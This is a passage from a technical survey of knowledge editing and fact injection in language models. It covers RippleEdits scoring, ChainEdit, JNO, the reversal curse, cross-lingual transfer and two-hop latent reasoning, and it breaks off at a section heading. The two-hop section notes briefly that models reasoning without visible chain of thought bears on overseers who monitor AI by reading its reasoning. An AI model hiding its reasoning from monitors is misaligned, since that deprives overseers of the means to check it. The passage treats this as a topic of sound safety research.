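In the PropMEND paper, Liu and colleagues checked how many RippleEdits questions a model could answer by copying. In their test set of 500 edits, 31.9% of the questions have an accepted answer that appears word for word in the injected sentence.

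The Prince example shows why the share varies between criteria. In Compositionality II and subject aliasing, the answer is always the new object, so 100% of the questions are verbatim. The share is 55.2% for logical generalisation because the answer is often the edit's subject, as "Prince" is here. In Compositionality I, the answer is something about Carminowe that the sentence doesn't mention, and only 11.7% of the questions are verbatim. The share for preservation is 81.9% because the accepted answers often include the new object along with the old ones.

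Liu and colleagues then injected each fact into Llama-3.2-1B, which they had first trained to give short answers, and scored verbatim and non-verbatim questions separately. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The table covers the four efficacy criteria, and its last column gives the average of the two scores, weighted by the number of questions.

| Method | Verbatim (1,373 questions) | Non-verbatim (1,586 questions) | Pooled |
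|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| In-context baseline | 36.7% | 22.4% | 29.0% |
| Continued pretraining | 76.0% | 7.8% | 39.4% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% | 34.3% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 14.7% |

Continued pretraining has the best pooled score here, ten points above putting the fact in the prompt. But on non-verbatim questions, which the model can't answer by copying, it does slightly worse than no injection at all. MEMIT has a poor pooled score but is the only one of the three weight-changing methods that improves on the unedited model on non-verbatim questions. It gains 3.5 points on them, compared with 13.2 for putting the fact in the prompt. PropMEND matched that level after meta-training on such questions.

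The scores differ even more by criterion. After continued pretraining, the model answered 89.3% of Compositionality II questions correctly and 10.4% of Compositionality I questions, although both require two hops. A likely explanation is that training on one sentence made the model answer almost any related question with that sentence's object. Accuracy on specificity questions with non-verbatim answers fell from 27.7% to 16.0%, which is consistent with this explanation. But the order of the hops also differs between the two criteria, so copying may not explain the whole gap.

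String matching can also distort scores. On the verbatim specificity questions, the unedited model scored 90.9% by exact match and 13.2% according to the judge. The string search covered the question as well as the answer, and the question often contained an accepted answer.

### When the model lacks the other fact

Non-verbatim questions have a different weakness because they require a second fact, which the model may never have learned. In Liu and colleagues' example, a model learns that Keir Starmer is prime minister and is then asked to name the prime minister's siblings. If it doesn't know who Starmer's siblings are, it will fail however well the new fact propagates. Many RippleEdits questions involve obscure people and places, which probably helps explain why even the in-context baseline answers only 22.4% of the non-verbatim ones correctly.

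Cohen and colleagues' filter drops questions that rely on facts a model doesn't know, so each model is tested on a different set. The filter kept 29% of the questions about recent facts for GPT-2 XL and 94% of those about popular entities for GPT-3. Liu and colleagues kept every question so that all methods were tested on the same ones, but they therefore counted a model's missing background knowledge as a failure to propagate the new fact.

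Dong and colleagues tried to separate the two by making three variants of the popular-entity questions. They tested Llama-3-8B on these after edits with MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT that works better with several facts about one subject. The two-hop column combines both kinds of compositionality.

| Version of the test | Logical generalisation | Two-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 19.3% | 33.2% |
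| Only questions whose other facts the model knows | 19.5% | 34.6% |
| The model's own answers replace the other facts | 19.6% | 30.7% |
| The prompt supplies the other facts | 33.1% | 68.4% |

The values in the second and third rows are almost the same as those in the first, but they should be much higher if missing knowledge were the main obstacle. So the model usually has both the edit and the older fact but doesn't combine them.

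The jump in the last row is harder to interpret because some of it comes from the prompts making questions easier. A prompt that supplies the second fact of a Compositionality I question, such as Carminowe's profession, also contains the answer. For Compositionality II, a prompt stating that Prince founded Paisley Park Records reduces the question to one hop. Logical generalisation stays at 33.1% even with this help.

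Controlled RippleEdit, the set with Adam Jacobson, largely avoids the problem by using well-known countries, people and organisations, and its results support the same conclusion. Continued pretraining raised the two-hop score of Qwen-2.5-1.5B by only 4 points, to 12.0%, and MEMIT raised it by 8, to 16.0%. Both scores are far below the in-context baseline of 63.1%.

### Editing in the consequences

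If editing a fact into a model doesn't also update the facts that follow from it, an alternative is to derive those facts first and edit them in too. ChainEdit does this with logical rules. To find rules for a relation, Dong and colleagues sampled 10,000 Wikidata facts that use it and searched for other routes of up to three hops between the same subject and object. For instance, a person's birthplace and the country it belongs to often lead to the person's nationality. This produced 3,120 candidate rules. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each was generally true, and kept about 180.

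In ChainEdit's example, the edit makes Carol the father of Alice. One rule states that a person's mother is the father's spouse. ChainEdit prompts the model with "The spouse of Carol is", gets "Mary", and forms a new triplet, (Alice, mother, Mary). An ordinary editing method then writes both facts into the weights together.

With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. Two facts about Alice have nearly the same key but need different values, so they interfere. With MEMIT-Merge, which was designed for this conflict, logical generalisation rose from 19.3% to 61.5% and 98.2% of edits succeeded.

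The editor teaches the model the derived facts directly, so these large gains mostly do not measure propagation. A high score shows that the rules covered the tested consequences, and Dong and colleagues mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses. On two-hop questions, MEMIT's score rose only from 34.3% to 37.4%. A LoRA adapter's score rose more, from 41.7% to 51.0%, so some wider benefit is possible.

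The effect of missing facts on test scores is easier to see when an editing method works. ChainEdit with MEMIT-Merge scored 61.5% on logical generalisation, and 71.0% when Dong and colleagues kept only questions whose other facts the model knew. ChainEdit derives its new facts from the model's own knowledge, so it loses marks wherever that knowledge disagrees with Wikidata.

Rules also reveal an ambiguity in the tests. If an edit makes two people siblings and they have different fathers on record, changing either person's father to match the other's would be consistent, but the two changes can't both be right. ChainEdit's rule format includes both and leaves the choice to whoever makes the edit. A benchmark that accepts only one will mark some sensible answers wrong.

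### What happens to neighbouring facts

Changing related facts while leaving others alone can be hard. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, using five editing methods on GPT-J. For each edit in RippleEdits, they collected neighbouring facts that should change and neighbouring facts that shouldn't. They then measured how many of the first group the edited model got right and how many of the second went from right to wrong.

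| Editor | Should change, and did correctly | Should stay, but went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

The results in the right-hand column are surprising, particularly for AlphaEdit, which was designed to protect old facts. Its projection protects facts about unrelated subjects, but many of the neighbours here are other facts about the edited subject. These have almost the same key as the edited fact, so they probably receive the edit at nearly full strength. The results in the left-hand column are less reassuring than they look, because many of the facts that should change in RippleEdits have answers that appear in the edit itself.

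Huang and colleagues also compared edits by how similar the keys of neighbouring facts were to the edited fact's key. Neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same went wrong more often when their keys were closer to the edit's key. For facts that should have changed, results were better at moderate similarity but could be worse at very high similarity, because similar keys then had to produce different answers. These are correlations across existing facts, since the study did not vary similarity experimentally.

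Their own method, JNO, plans the values for the edit and its derived facts together before it changes any weights. As in ROME, each fact $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ that should make the model give the new object $o_i^*$. JNO chooses the values that minimise

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}\frac{\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2}{\lVert k_i-k_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}.$$

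The first term rewards the new answers. The second penalises large changes, and the penalty grows with $d_i$, the similarity between this key and the closest key of a fact to preserve. The third discourages very different values for nearly identical keys, and includes a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. JNO then rejects any edit whose planned values still don't produce the intended answers.

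On Llama-3-8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 58.2% on two-hop questions, compared with 62.7% and 47.5% for AlphaEdit combined with ChainEdit. Relation specificity rose from 55.6% to 72.4%. Removing the formula's second term mainly worsened results on facts that should stay the same, while removing the third mainly worsened results on facts that should change.

Every method in this comparison received derived facts along with the edit, so the scores need careful interpretation. The method listed as plain MEMIT scored 58.3% on logical generalisation, close to the 58.7% that Dong and colleagues measured for MEMIT with ChainEdit and about three times their figure for MEMIT alone. The name "MEMIT" can therefore refer to an editor given only the edited fact or to one also given its consequences.

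### Conflicting facts and wholly new ones

Most facts in RippleEdits and MQuAKE contradict something a model may already know. *MIRAGE* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, a benchmark that also includes facts about things the model has never encountered. About 60% of its 3,100 multi-hop questions have two hops. In 2,639 of the 3,100, an altered fact conflicts with what the model knows. The other 461 lead to an invented country, such as Fyldros, whose capital is Nolvar.

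Most of the methods tested on NEXUS retrieve these facts from a store and place them in the prompt, instead of writing them into the weights. The exception is MEMIT, which on LLaMA-2-7B answered 13.8% of the questions with one edit and 1.8% with all the edits. MeLLo scored 28.3% and 14.9%. Xu and colleagues group it with MEMIT as a weight-editing method, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as keeping edits in an external store. NEXUS therefore offers very little evidence about whether new facts written into the weights propagate better than conflicting ones, and its main results also pool the two kinds.

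After one edit with MEMIT, the model got 13.8% of final answers right but only 4.9% of intermediate answers. Some of the correct final answers must therefore have come from guesses or from a route other than the intended chain.

The proposed system, also called MIRAGE, splits a question into hops, retrieves a fact for each and checks whether the answer fits. If it doesn't, the system asks the model how likely the answer is to be true. It uses the retrieved fact if the model's confidence is low and keeps the model's own answer if it is high. Keeping the model's answer is puzzling when the facts conflict, because that answer is the outdated one. On NEXUS with GPT-4o and one edit, MIRAGE scored 73.7%, against 52.2% for PokeMQA, an earlier system that also answers hop by hop.

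Much of the benefit seems to come from making the model follow the reasoning steps. With GPT-3.5 on MQuAKE, PokeMQA scored 61.3%. This rose to 64.0% with only the confidence check added, and to 67.9% with only the corrections to the reasoning steps. Those corrections include a template that forces the model to write out sub-questions. On NEXUS, the two additions helped about equally.

Scores on MQuAKE also depend on the version of the benchmark. With GPT-4o and one edit, PokeMQA scored 63.7% on the older questions and 36.3% on a revised set, MQuAKE-Remastered.

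### Reasoning aloud from a supplied edit

A model with the new fact in its prompt can also write out each hop before it answers. Zhao and colleagues used RIPPLECOT to measure how much this helps. It shows the model five worked examples before the real question, each with a new fact, a question, a chain of thought and an answer. In the chain for the *Misery* question, the first step is that Dawkins is the author, the second is that Dawkins is a citizen of the United Kingdom, and the conclusion is that the author is British.

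| What the prompt contains | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The new fact | 67.2% | 20.6% |
| The new fact and "Think step by step" | 59.3% | 20.0% |
| The new fact and five worked examples | 81.7% | 87.3% |

On MQuAKE, asking GPT-J and Vicuna-7B to reason didn't help, but showing them examples of the reasoning helped a lot, especially Vicuna-7B. GPT-4o needed the examples less, scoring 79.1% with the instruction alone and 87.9% with examples. For comparison, ROME scored 18.1% on GPT-J and 12.2% on Vicuna-7B.

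The worked examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they also showed the model what the benchmark's chains look like. When language models wrote the examples without seeing any from MQuAKE, GPT-J's score ranged from 69.5%, with examples it wrote itself, to 80.8%, with examples by GPT-4. The lowest score is barely above the score from supplying the fact alone. The paper gives 80.1% and 87.3% in other tables for what seems to be the same GPT-J result, so differences of a few points don't mean much.

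On RippleEdits, RIPPLECOT scored 89.8% with Vicuna-7B but only 47.5% with GPT-J, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2%. These are pooled scores, so they don't separate out either method's results on questions that can't be answered by copying.

*RIPPLECOT* does not change the model's weights. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, instead train the model to reason from edits in general. Their method, CoT2Edit, first fine-tunes the model on written reasoning chains, each based on an edited fact. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers in the required format. When a question arrives, the system retrieves the most similar edit and adds it to the prompt. Because the edited facts are stored outside the weights, anyone can update them without further training.

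Fu and colleagues report 92% accuracy when edits are written as ordinary text instead of triplets, and 89% on reworded questions when the store holds 20,000 to 30,000 facts. They built some of the training chains from the first 2,000 entries of MQuAKE, which is also one of their test benchmarks, so the multi-hop scores on MQuAKE are weaker evidence that the skill generalises to unfamiliar questions.

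## Fine-tuning on invented facts: wording, direction and language

When researchers edit a fact about a real person, they can't be sure what the model had already learned about that person. Even without an edit, a model that correctly names Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have extracted it from a biography or been trained on the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that removing the question from the training text would not settle this, because rephrased or French versions might remain. Invented facts avoid this problem because the model cannot have been trained on the answer before, and the experimenters know every wording, order and language in which the fact appeared.

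### One wording or many

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the employer's city. They wrote six-sentence biographies that present these attributes in that order, drawing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." They trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million weights) from scratch on everyone's biographies. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning could teach the model how to answer such questions, but it had to learn the answers for the second half from the biographies.

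With one biography per person, the model memorised the text. Given the preceding words, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half. Even that figure overstates its ability, because always guessing New York gets the employer's city right 13.7% of the time, and much of the rest came from dates of birth, where accuracy was 33%. A model with 682 million weights failed in the same way after training on every biography 1,350 times.

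The results changed completely when the same facts appeared in several forms.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, usual sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, usual sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, in five shuffled orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences five times helped more than rewording them five times, although shuffling adds no new phrases. Adding a French translation raised accuracy to about 40%.

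### What the model attaches the fact to

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by where the model stores each fact. By the time the model has to predict Anya's employer, it has read her birthday, birth city, university and subject. Together these identify her as well as her name does, so the model can learn that somebody with this birthday who studied communications at MIT works for Meta. A question that gives only her name then lacks the details the model learned to use. This would also explain why dates of birth were the exception, since they come straight after the name. When the order varies, only the name reliably comes before every attribute.

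To test the idea, they trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the model's internal states. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe placed just before the first attribute identified the employer only about 2% of the time, and accuracy stayed low until the token right before the employer's name. With five shuffled wordings, the probe was almost always right from the start. With five wordings in a fixed order, its accuracy was 5.5%, and replacing every "she" with the person's full name raised this to 98.1%. They gave a second probe only the name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. The look-up at the subject's name that Meng and colleagues traced in GPT-2 XL may therefore depend partly on the variety of web text.

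Not every fact needs rewording, though. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training produced 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with single biographies. That mixture was 80% questions, far more than in normal training text.

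Some pretrained models can memorise facts in one wording and, after a little more training, recall them in another. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, which stood for a relation such as "mother". After 20 passes, they fine-tuned it for one pass on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using an ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" The model answered correctly for 76% of the facts left out of this second stage, up from an average of 36% before it. For facts about authors, a single example repeated eight times was enough for about 75% accuracy on new wordings. More memorisation also helped. After the same fine-tuning on 50 author facts, accuracy on new wordings was 35% for a model that had made 3 passes through the original pairs and 98% for one that had made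 20.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Wu and colleagues' training text, only the symbol separates the subject from the object, so the model can attach the fact to little except the name. Qwen's pretraining data also describes many real people in varied wordings, which may have the same effect as the celebrity biographies. But pretraining isn't always enough, since Allen-Zhu and Li mention later work that found the same extraction problem in a pretrained Llama-7B.

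### The reversal curse

Paraphrases of a fact don't help if they all present it in the opposite order from the question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to invent celebrities with descriptions that fit nobody else, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty celebrities always appeared with the name before the description, and thirty with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared, making 3,600 short documents in total. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these documents and tested it with new wordings.

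| Order in the training text | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The model's probabilities show no partial learning behind the zeros. When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description, the right name was no more probable than a random one in any of 12 training runs, which covered four model sizes. The smallest model also scored 0% in the reverse direction after training on a larger set of 40,000 documents.

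When the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it between 97% and 100% of the time, so they could make the inference from a fact in the prompt. The same asymmetry is milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

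Next-token training offers a simple explanation. If $A$ comes before $B$ in a sentence, the training loss is, leaving out the connecting words,

$$-\log p(A)-\log p(B\mid A).$$

The loss has no term for predicting $A$ from $B$. The weight update may put information about the film into the model's representation of Daphne Barrington, but the loss gives no reward for putting information about her into its representation of the film. Berglund and colleagues call the update "myopic". In principle the loss does constrain the reverse direction, because Bayes' rule gives $p(A\mid B)$ once $p(A)$, $p(B\mid A)$ and $p(B)$ are known. But a language model doesn't carry out that calculation when it answers a question, because it only predicts what comes next in the text.

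*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) argues against another possible explanation, that models don't understand inverse relations. Its evidence comes from controlled experiments in which training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly equal. A fair test must use the correct inverse, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses. The reverse of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", and only swapping the names would make the statement false.

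### Training that makes reversal possible

If the loss is the problem, a different loss should help. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two kinds of training that hide words anywhere in a sentence and make the model restore them. One used BERT, a model that reads text in both directions. The other trained Gemma-3 4B, an ordinary left-to-right model, to predict the complete sentence from a version with gaps. Most facts appeared in both directions in the training text, but the test facts appeared in only one. On the invented celebrities, ordinary next-token training stayed near 0% in reverse, while the gap-filling version of Gemma reached 45.0% and BERT reached 86.4%.

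The researchers then repeated the gap-filling but never hid the first entity, so the models never had to predict $A$ from $B$. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this test. Even the successful models apparently stored the two directions separately, so a model that answers in both directions may have learned two facts rather than one. In the models' feed-forward layers, the state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. However, the researchers measured these distances on only 20 facts, and a nonlinear link remains possible.

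Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, tried to get reversal without a new loss or reversed facts. They added statements that seem to say nothing, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer in which a single matrix turns the name in a question into scores for possible answers. For one couple, and ignoring the relation words, let the columns stand for questions about Alice and Bob, and the rows for the answers "Alice" and "Bob". Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" requires a 1 in the lower left corner. The added identities require 1s on the diagonal as well:

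$$M_{\text{forward}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&x\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{with identities}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The entry $x$ is the reverse link, from Bob to Alice, which the data don't specify. Under the paper's assumptions, gradient descent favours the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), roughly the one with the simplest pattern. The first matrix has norm $1+|x|$, so $x$ stays at 0. The second has norm $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ at $x=0$ and 2 at $x=1$, so filling in the reverse link is the simpler solution. Ma and colleagues prove a version of this with many couples and with relation words. They assume that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, so the model must in effect already treat the relations as inverses.

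In a real model, the trick depended more on wording. On 100 invented couples, the plain identities did not help Llama-3.2-1B. Training on the question "The wife of Alice's husband is?" with the answer "Alice" raised reverse accuracy from near zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for single-token names but only 10% for three-token names. The models also tended to repeat the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. No training sentence stated that Bob's wife is Alice, so the improvement is more than memorisation. But the question does train the model to predict "Alice" after the word "wife", which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that the missing entity has to be a prediction target.

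### The same text in the prompt and in the weights

Berglund and colleagues' comparison was uneven in one respect, because the fine-tuned model had to learn thousands of documents while the prompt contained only the relevant statement. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more even. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a training set or put that whole set in its prompt (an eighth of it for the largest sets). They then checked which of several candidate answers the model assigned the highest probability.

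The model almost always answered questions about the invented celebrities correctly when the documents were in its prompt, but almost always incorrectly after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates because it always gave higher probability to names that had appeared at the end of a training sentence, and the correct names never had. At least in this test, a score near zero reflects a strong bias towards certain names as well as missing knowledge.

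Their own datasets use nonsense words. One has 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different introductions, and tests whether the model favours "glon are less dangerous than femp" over "glon are more dangerous than femp". Putting the facts in the prompt still beat fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Nonsense words seem to make long prompts harder for the model to use, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered accuracy when the facts were in the prompt.

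Another dataset has 69 syllogisms. After "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon.", the model has to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements about yomp and troff. Fine-tuning did better than chance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that word association is enough for some syllogisms, since a model that has learned "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without any logic. Association gives wrong answers for most other forms, and putting the premises in the prompt worked much better overall.

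The richest dataset describes 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense in place of every noun, verb and adjective. Dogs are "gruds", mammals are "abmes" and warm-blooded is "rony". The facts are spread over 2,200 short articles. Models fine-tuned on these articles reversed facts more often than chance, so the reversal curse was not absolute. Related facts may have helped. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, could connect eagles with birds indirectly. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning on reversals and syllogisms. Neither method did well on categories for which the training text gave only the parent category, so that all other properties had to be inferred.

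Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the fine-tuning. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to draw conclusions from each document with the rest of the training set in its context. Adding this text to the fine-tuning data brought accuracy on the celebrities close to that of prompting, and above it on many of the other tests. The added text helped more when they split the documents into single sentences. If a rephrasing follows the original in the same document, the model can predict it from the text above, so training does less to make the model store the fact. Splitting did not reliably help without the added text.

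These gains come partly from teaching the model the answers, as with ChainEdit, because the added text can contain the same reversals that appear in the test. The result is still useful because the model could infer the consequences from text in its prompt and then be trained on them. Other researchers have done this with far more generated text. The prompt's advantage also depends on the model. On a smaller Gemini model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning did better than the prompt on some tests, including syllogisms.

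### Translation

Translating a fact rewords it completely, and sometimes changes the alphabet too. Allen-Zhu and Li used French biographies in addition to English ones. A harder test is to teach a fact in only one language and ask about it in another.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with 2,048 invented facts, for example that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on equal amounts of two languages and inserted each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, using varied documents. They then fitted the accuracy on questions in language $A$ as

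$$\text{acc}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count how often the model saw the fact in each language. The ratio $\beta_B/\beta_A$ is the value of reading a fact in the other language, as a share of the value of reading it in the language of the question. The scores below average both directions. Slightly negative ones are noise around zero.

| Training languages | Model size | Score |
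|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| The same, with half of each token's vector shared | 360 million | 82.7% |
| English and Arabic, translated word by word | 360 million | 12.6% |
| English and Russian, translated word by word | 360 million | 23.3% |

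Taken literally, the first score means that a model must be trained on a fact about a hundred times in Arabic to gain as much in English as it would from training on it once in English. Mixing languages within documents raised the score only to 2.2%, and training the model to produce similar internal states for a passage and its translation raised it to 2.5%.

Gaber and colleagues made two copies of English by duplicating the vocabulary, so that every word had one token number in the first copy and a different one in the second. The copies had identical grammar, meaning and division into tokens, but facts learned in one still didn't transfer to the other, even with 7 billion weights. The model learned a similar structure for each copy without linking the matching tokens. When the researchers gave each matching pair the same vector at the start, the score rose to 78.6%, but training then moved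 the vectors apart. Next-token prediction apparently puts little pressure on the model to connect two vocabularies that it can learn separately.

The word-by-word versions replaced each Arabic or Russian word with an English dictionary equivalent and kept the original grammar and word order. The shared tokens also had to match in meaning, since the Arabic score was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when Arabic was merely spelled in Latin letters. Separate tokens are therefore enough to block a fact, but they can't fully explain the results for real languages, because removing them still left 77% to 87% of the value unrecovered. Differences in grammar and an imperfect dictionary may account for some of that. The benefit also looks smaller in the 7-billion-weight model, where word-by-word translation raised the Arabic score from 5.9% to 12.5%.

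Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* that real facts also transfer poorly between languages. They continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had deleted 500 real facts. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned a fact's subject, a large majority of the facts the model knew in English did not carry over to Persian. Facts about people and places that are rare in English text hardly carried over at all, and facts about common ones did not always carry over either. The results depended heavily on which wrong answers the test used. If these were random, the model could match a Persian name with an Iranian city and appear to know the person's birthplace.

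After Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on facts in English only, it could recall them from questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. This may not be a true exception, because Qwen already knew those languages and the researchers seem to have translated the questions but not the names in them. If so, the name that leads to the fact would have kept the same tokens in every language.

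## Fine-tuning on invented facts: two-hop questions

A model that rewords, reverses or translates an injected fact is still repeating something from its training text. A two-hop question requires it to combine two facts, and when the facts are invented, researchers can be sure that no training text states the answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models about invented married couples and then asked where each person's spouse was born. They wanted to know whether a model can combine facts without writing anything down, which matters for safety because people who monitor an AI system by reading its chain of thought rely on its reasoning appearing there.

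### Russ, Hay and Showing

The researchers made up 693 chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token for Llama 3. The researchers wrote four kinds of question for every chain.

| Question | Expected answer | 450 demonstrated chains | 243 other chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ married to? | Russ is married to Hay. | Training | Training |
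| In which city was Hay born? | Hay was born in Showing. | Training | Training |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (step by step) | The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. | Training | Test |
| In which city was Russ's spouse born? (answer only) | Showing | Training | Test |

The demonstrated chains gave the models practice in combining facts, while the other 243 chains supplied facts that no training question combined. With 30 wordings of each question, there were $450\times4\times30+243\times2\times30=68{,}580$ training examples.

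Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts, with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on the one-hop questions. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they reasoned step by step. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance, even though the prompt included 20 worked examples and the two open models could output only valid answers.

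A score at chance could hide some partial learning, so Balesni and colleagues also compared two losses,

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log p(c_i\mid q_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log p(c_{\pi(i)}\mid q_i).$$

Here $q_i$ is a two-hop question, $c_i$ is the correct city, and $\pi$ shuffles the cities among the questions. If training had made "Showing" even slightly more probable for Russ than for other people, the left-hand loss would tend to fall below the right-hand loss. For Llama and Qwen, the two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so there was no sign of partial learning, as with the reversal curse.

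### What chain of thought contributes

Once the model has written "Hay", it has only a one-hop question left to answer, but it also needed training in writing out the steps. When the researchers removed the step-by-step examples from Llama's training data, it could still recall the individual facts but did much worse on two-hop questions with chain of thought. Training on the one-hop questions alone had a similar effect. Accuracy without chain of thought stayed at chance with every training mixture. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that, when the facts were in the prompt, GPT-J and Vicuna-7B benefited from examples of reasoning but not from an instruction to reason. Both results come from fairly small models, and models with extensive training in reasoning may not need the examples.

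Answering two-hop questions directly may also require a model to store more information. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small transformers from scratch and found evidence that a model must learn each fact twice to answer directly, but only once if it uses chain of thought.

### Both facts in one document or one prompt

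In the main experiment, the facts about Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace were in separate training documents. When Balesni and colleagues put the two facts next to each other in one document, Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions directly.

The loss suggests why. Leaving out the connecting words, separate documents train the model on

$$-\log p(\text{Hay}\mid\text{Russ})-\log p(\text{Showing}\mid\text{Hay}),$$

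and a shared document trains it on

$$-\log p(\text{Hay}\mid\text{Russ})-\log p(\text{Showing}\mid\text{Russ},\text{Hay}).$$

When both facts are in the same document, Russ's name is in the context when the model predicts "Showing", so the model can learn to link Russ to "Showing" without going through Hay.

Text between the two facts mattered only if it was about other couples. Adding that Russ is 1.75 m tall and likes bouldering changed little. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower on the right cities than on shuffled ones. Even the result with three other couples doesn't demonstrate two-hop reasoning, because a model that had learned only which names share a document could pick one of the document's four cities at random and be right a quarter of the time. The study has no control for this.

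Llama 3 8B also answered some questions directly without fine-tuning, when its prompt contained the two necessary facts mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. But models can still fail when the facts are in the prompt. In *Composition Collapse* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 94–97% of questions that chained spatial facts from its prompt and 73–79% of those about family relationships, but none of those that chained numerical offsets.

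### One new fact and one old one

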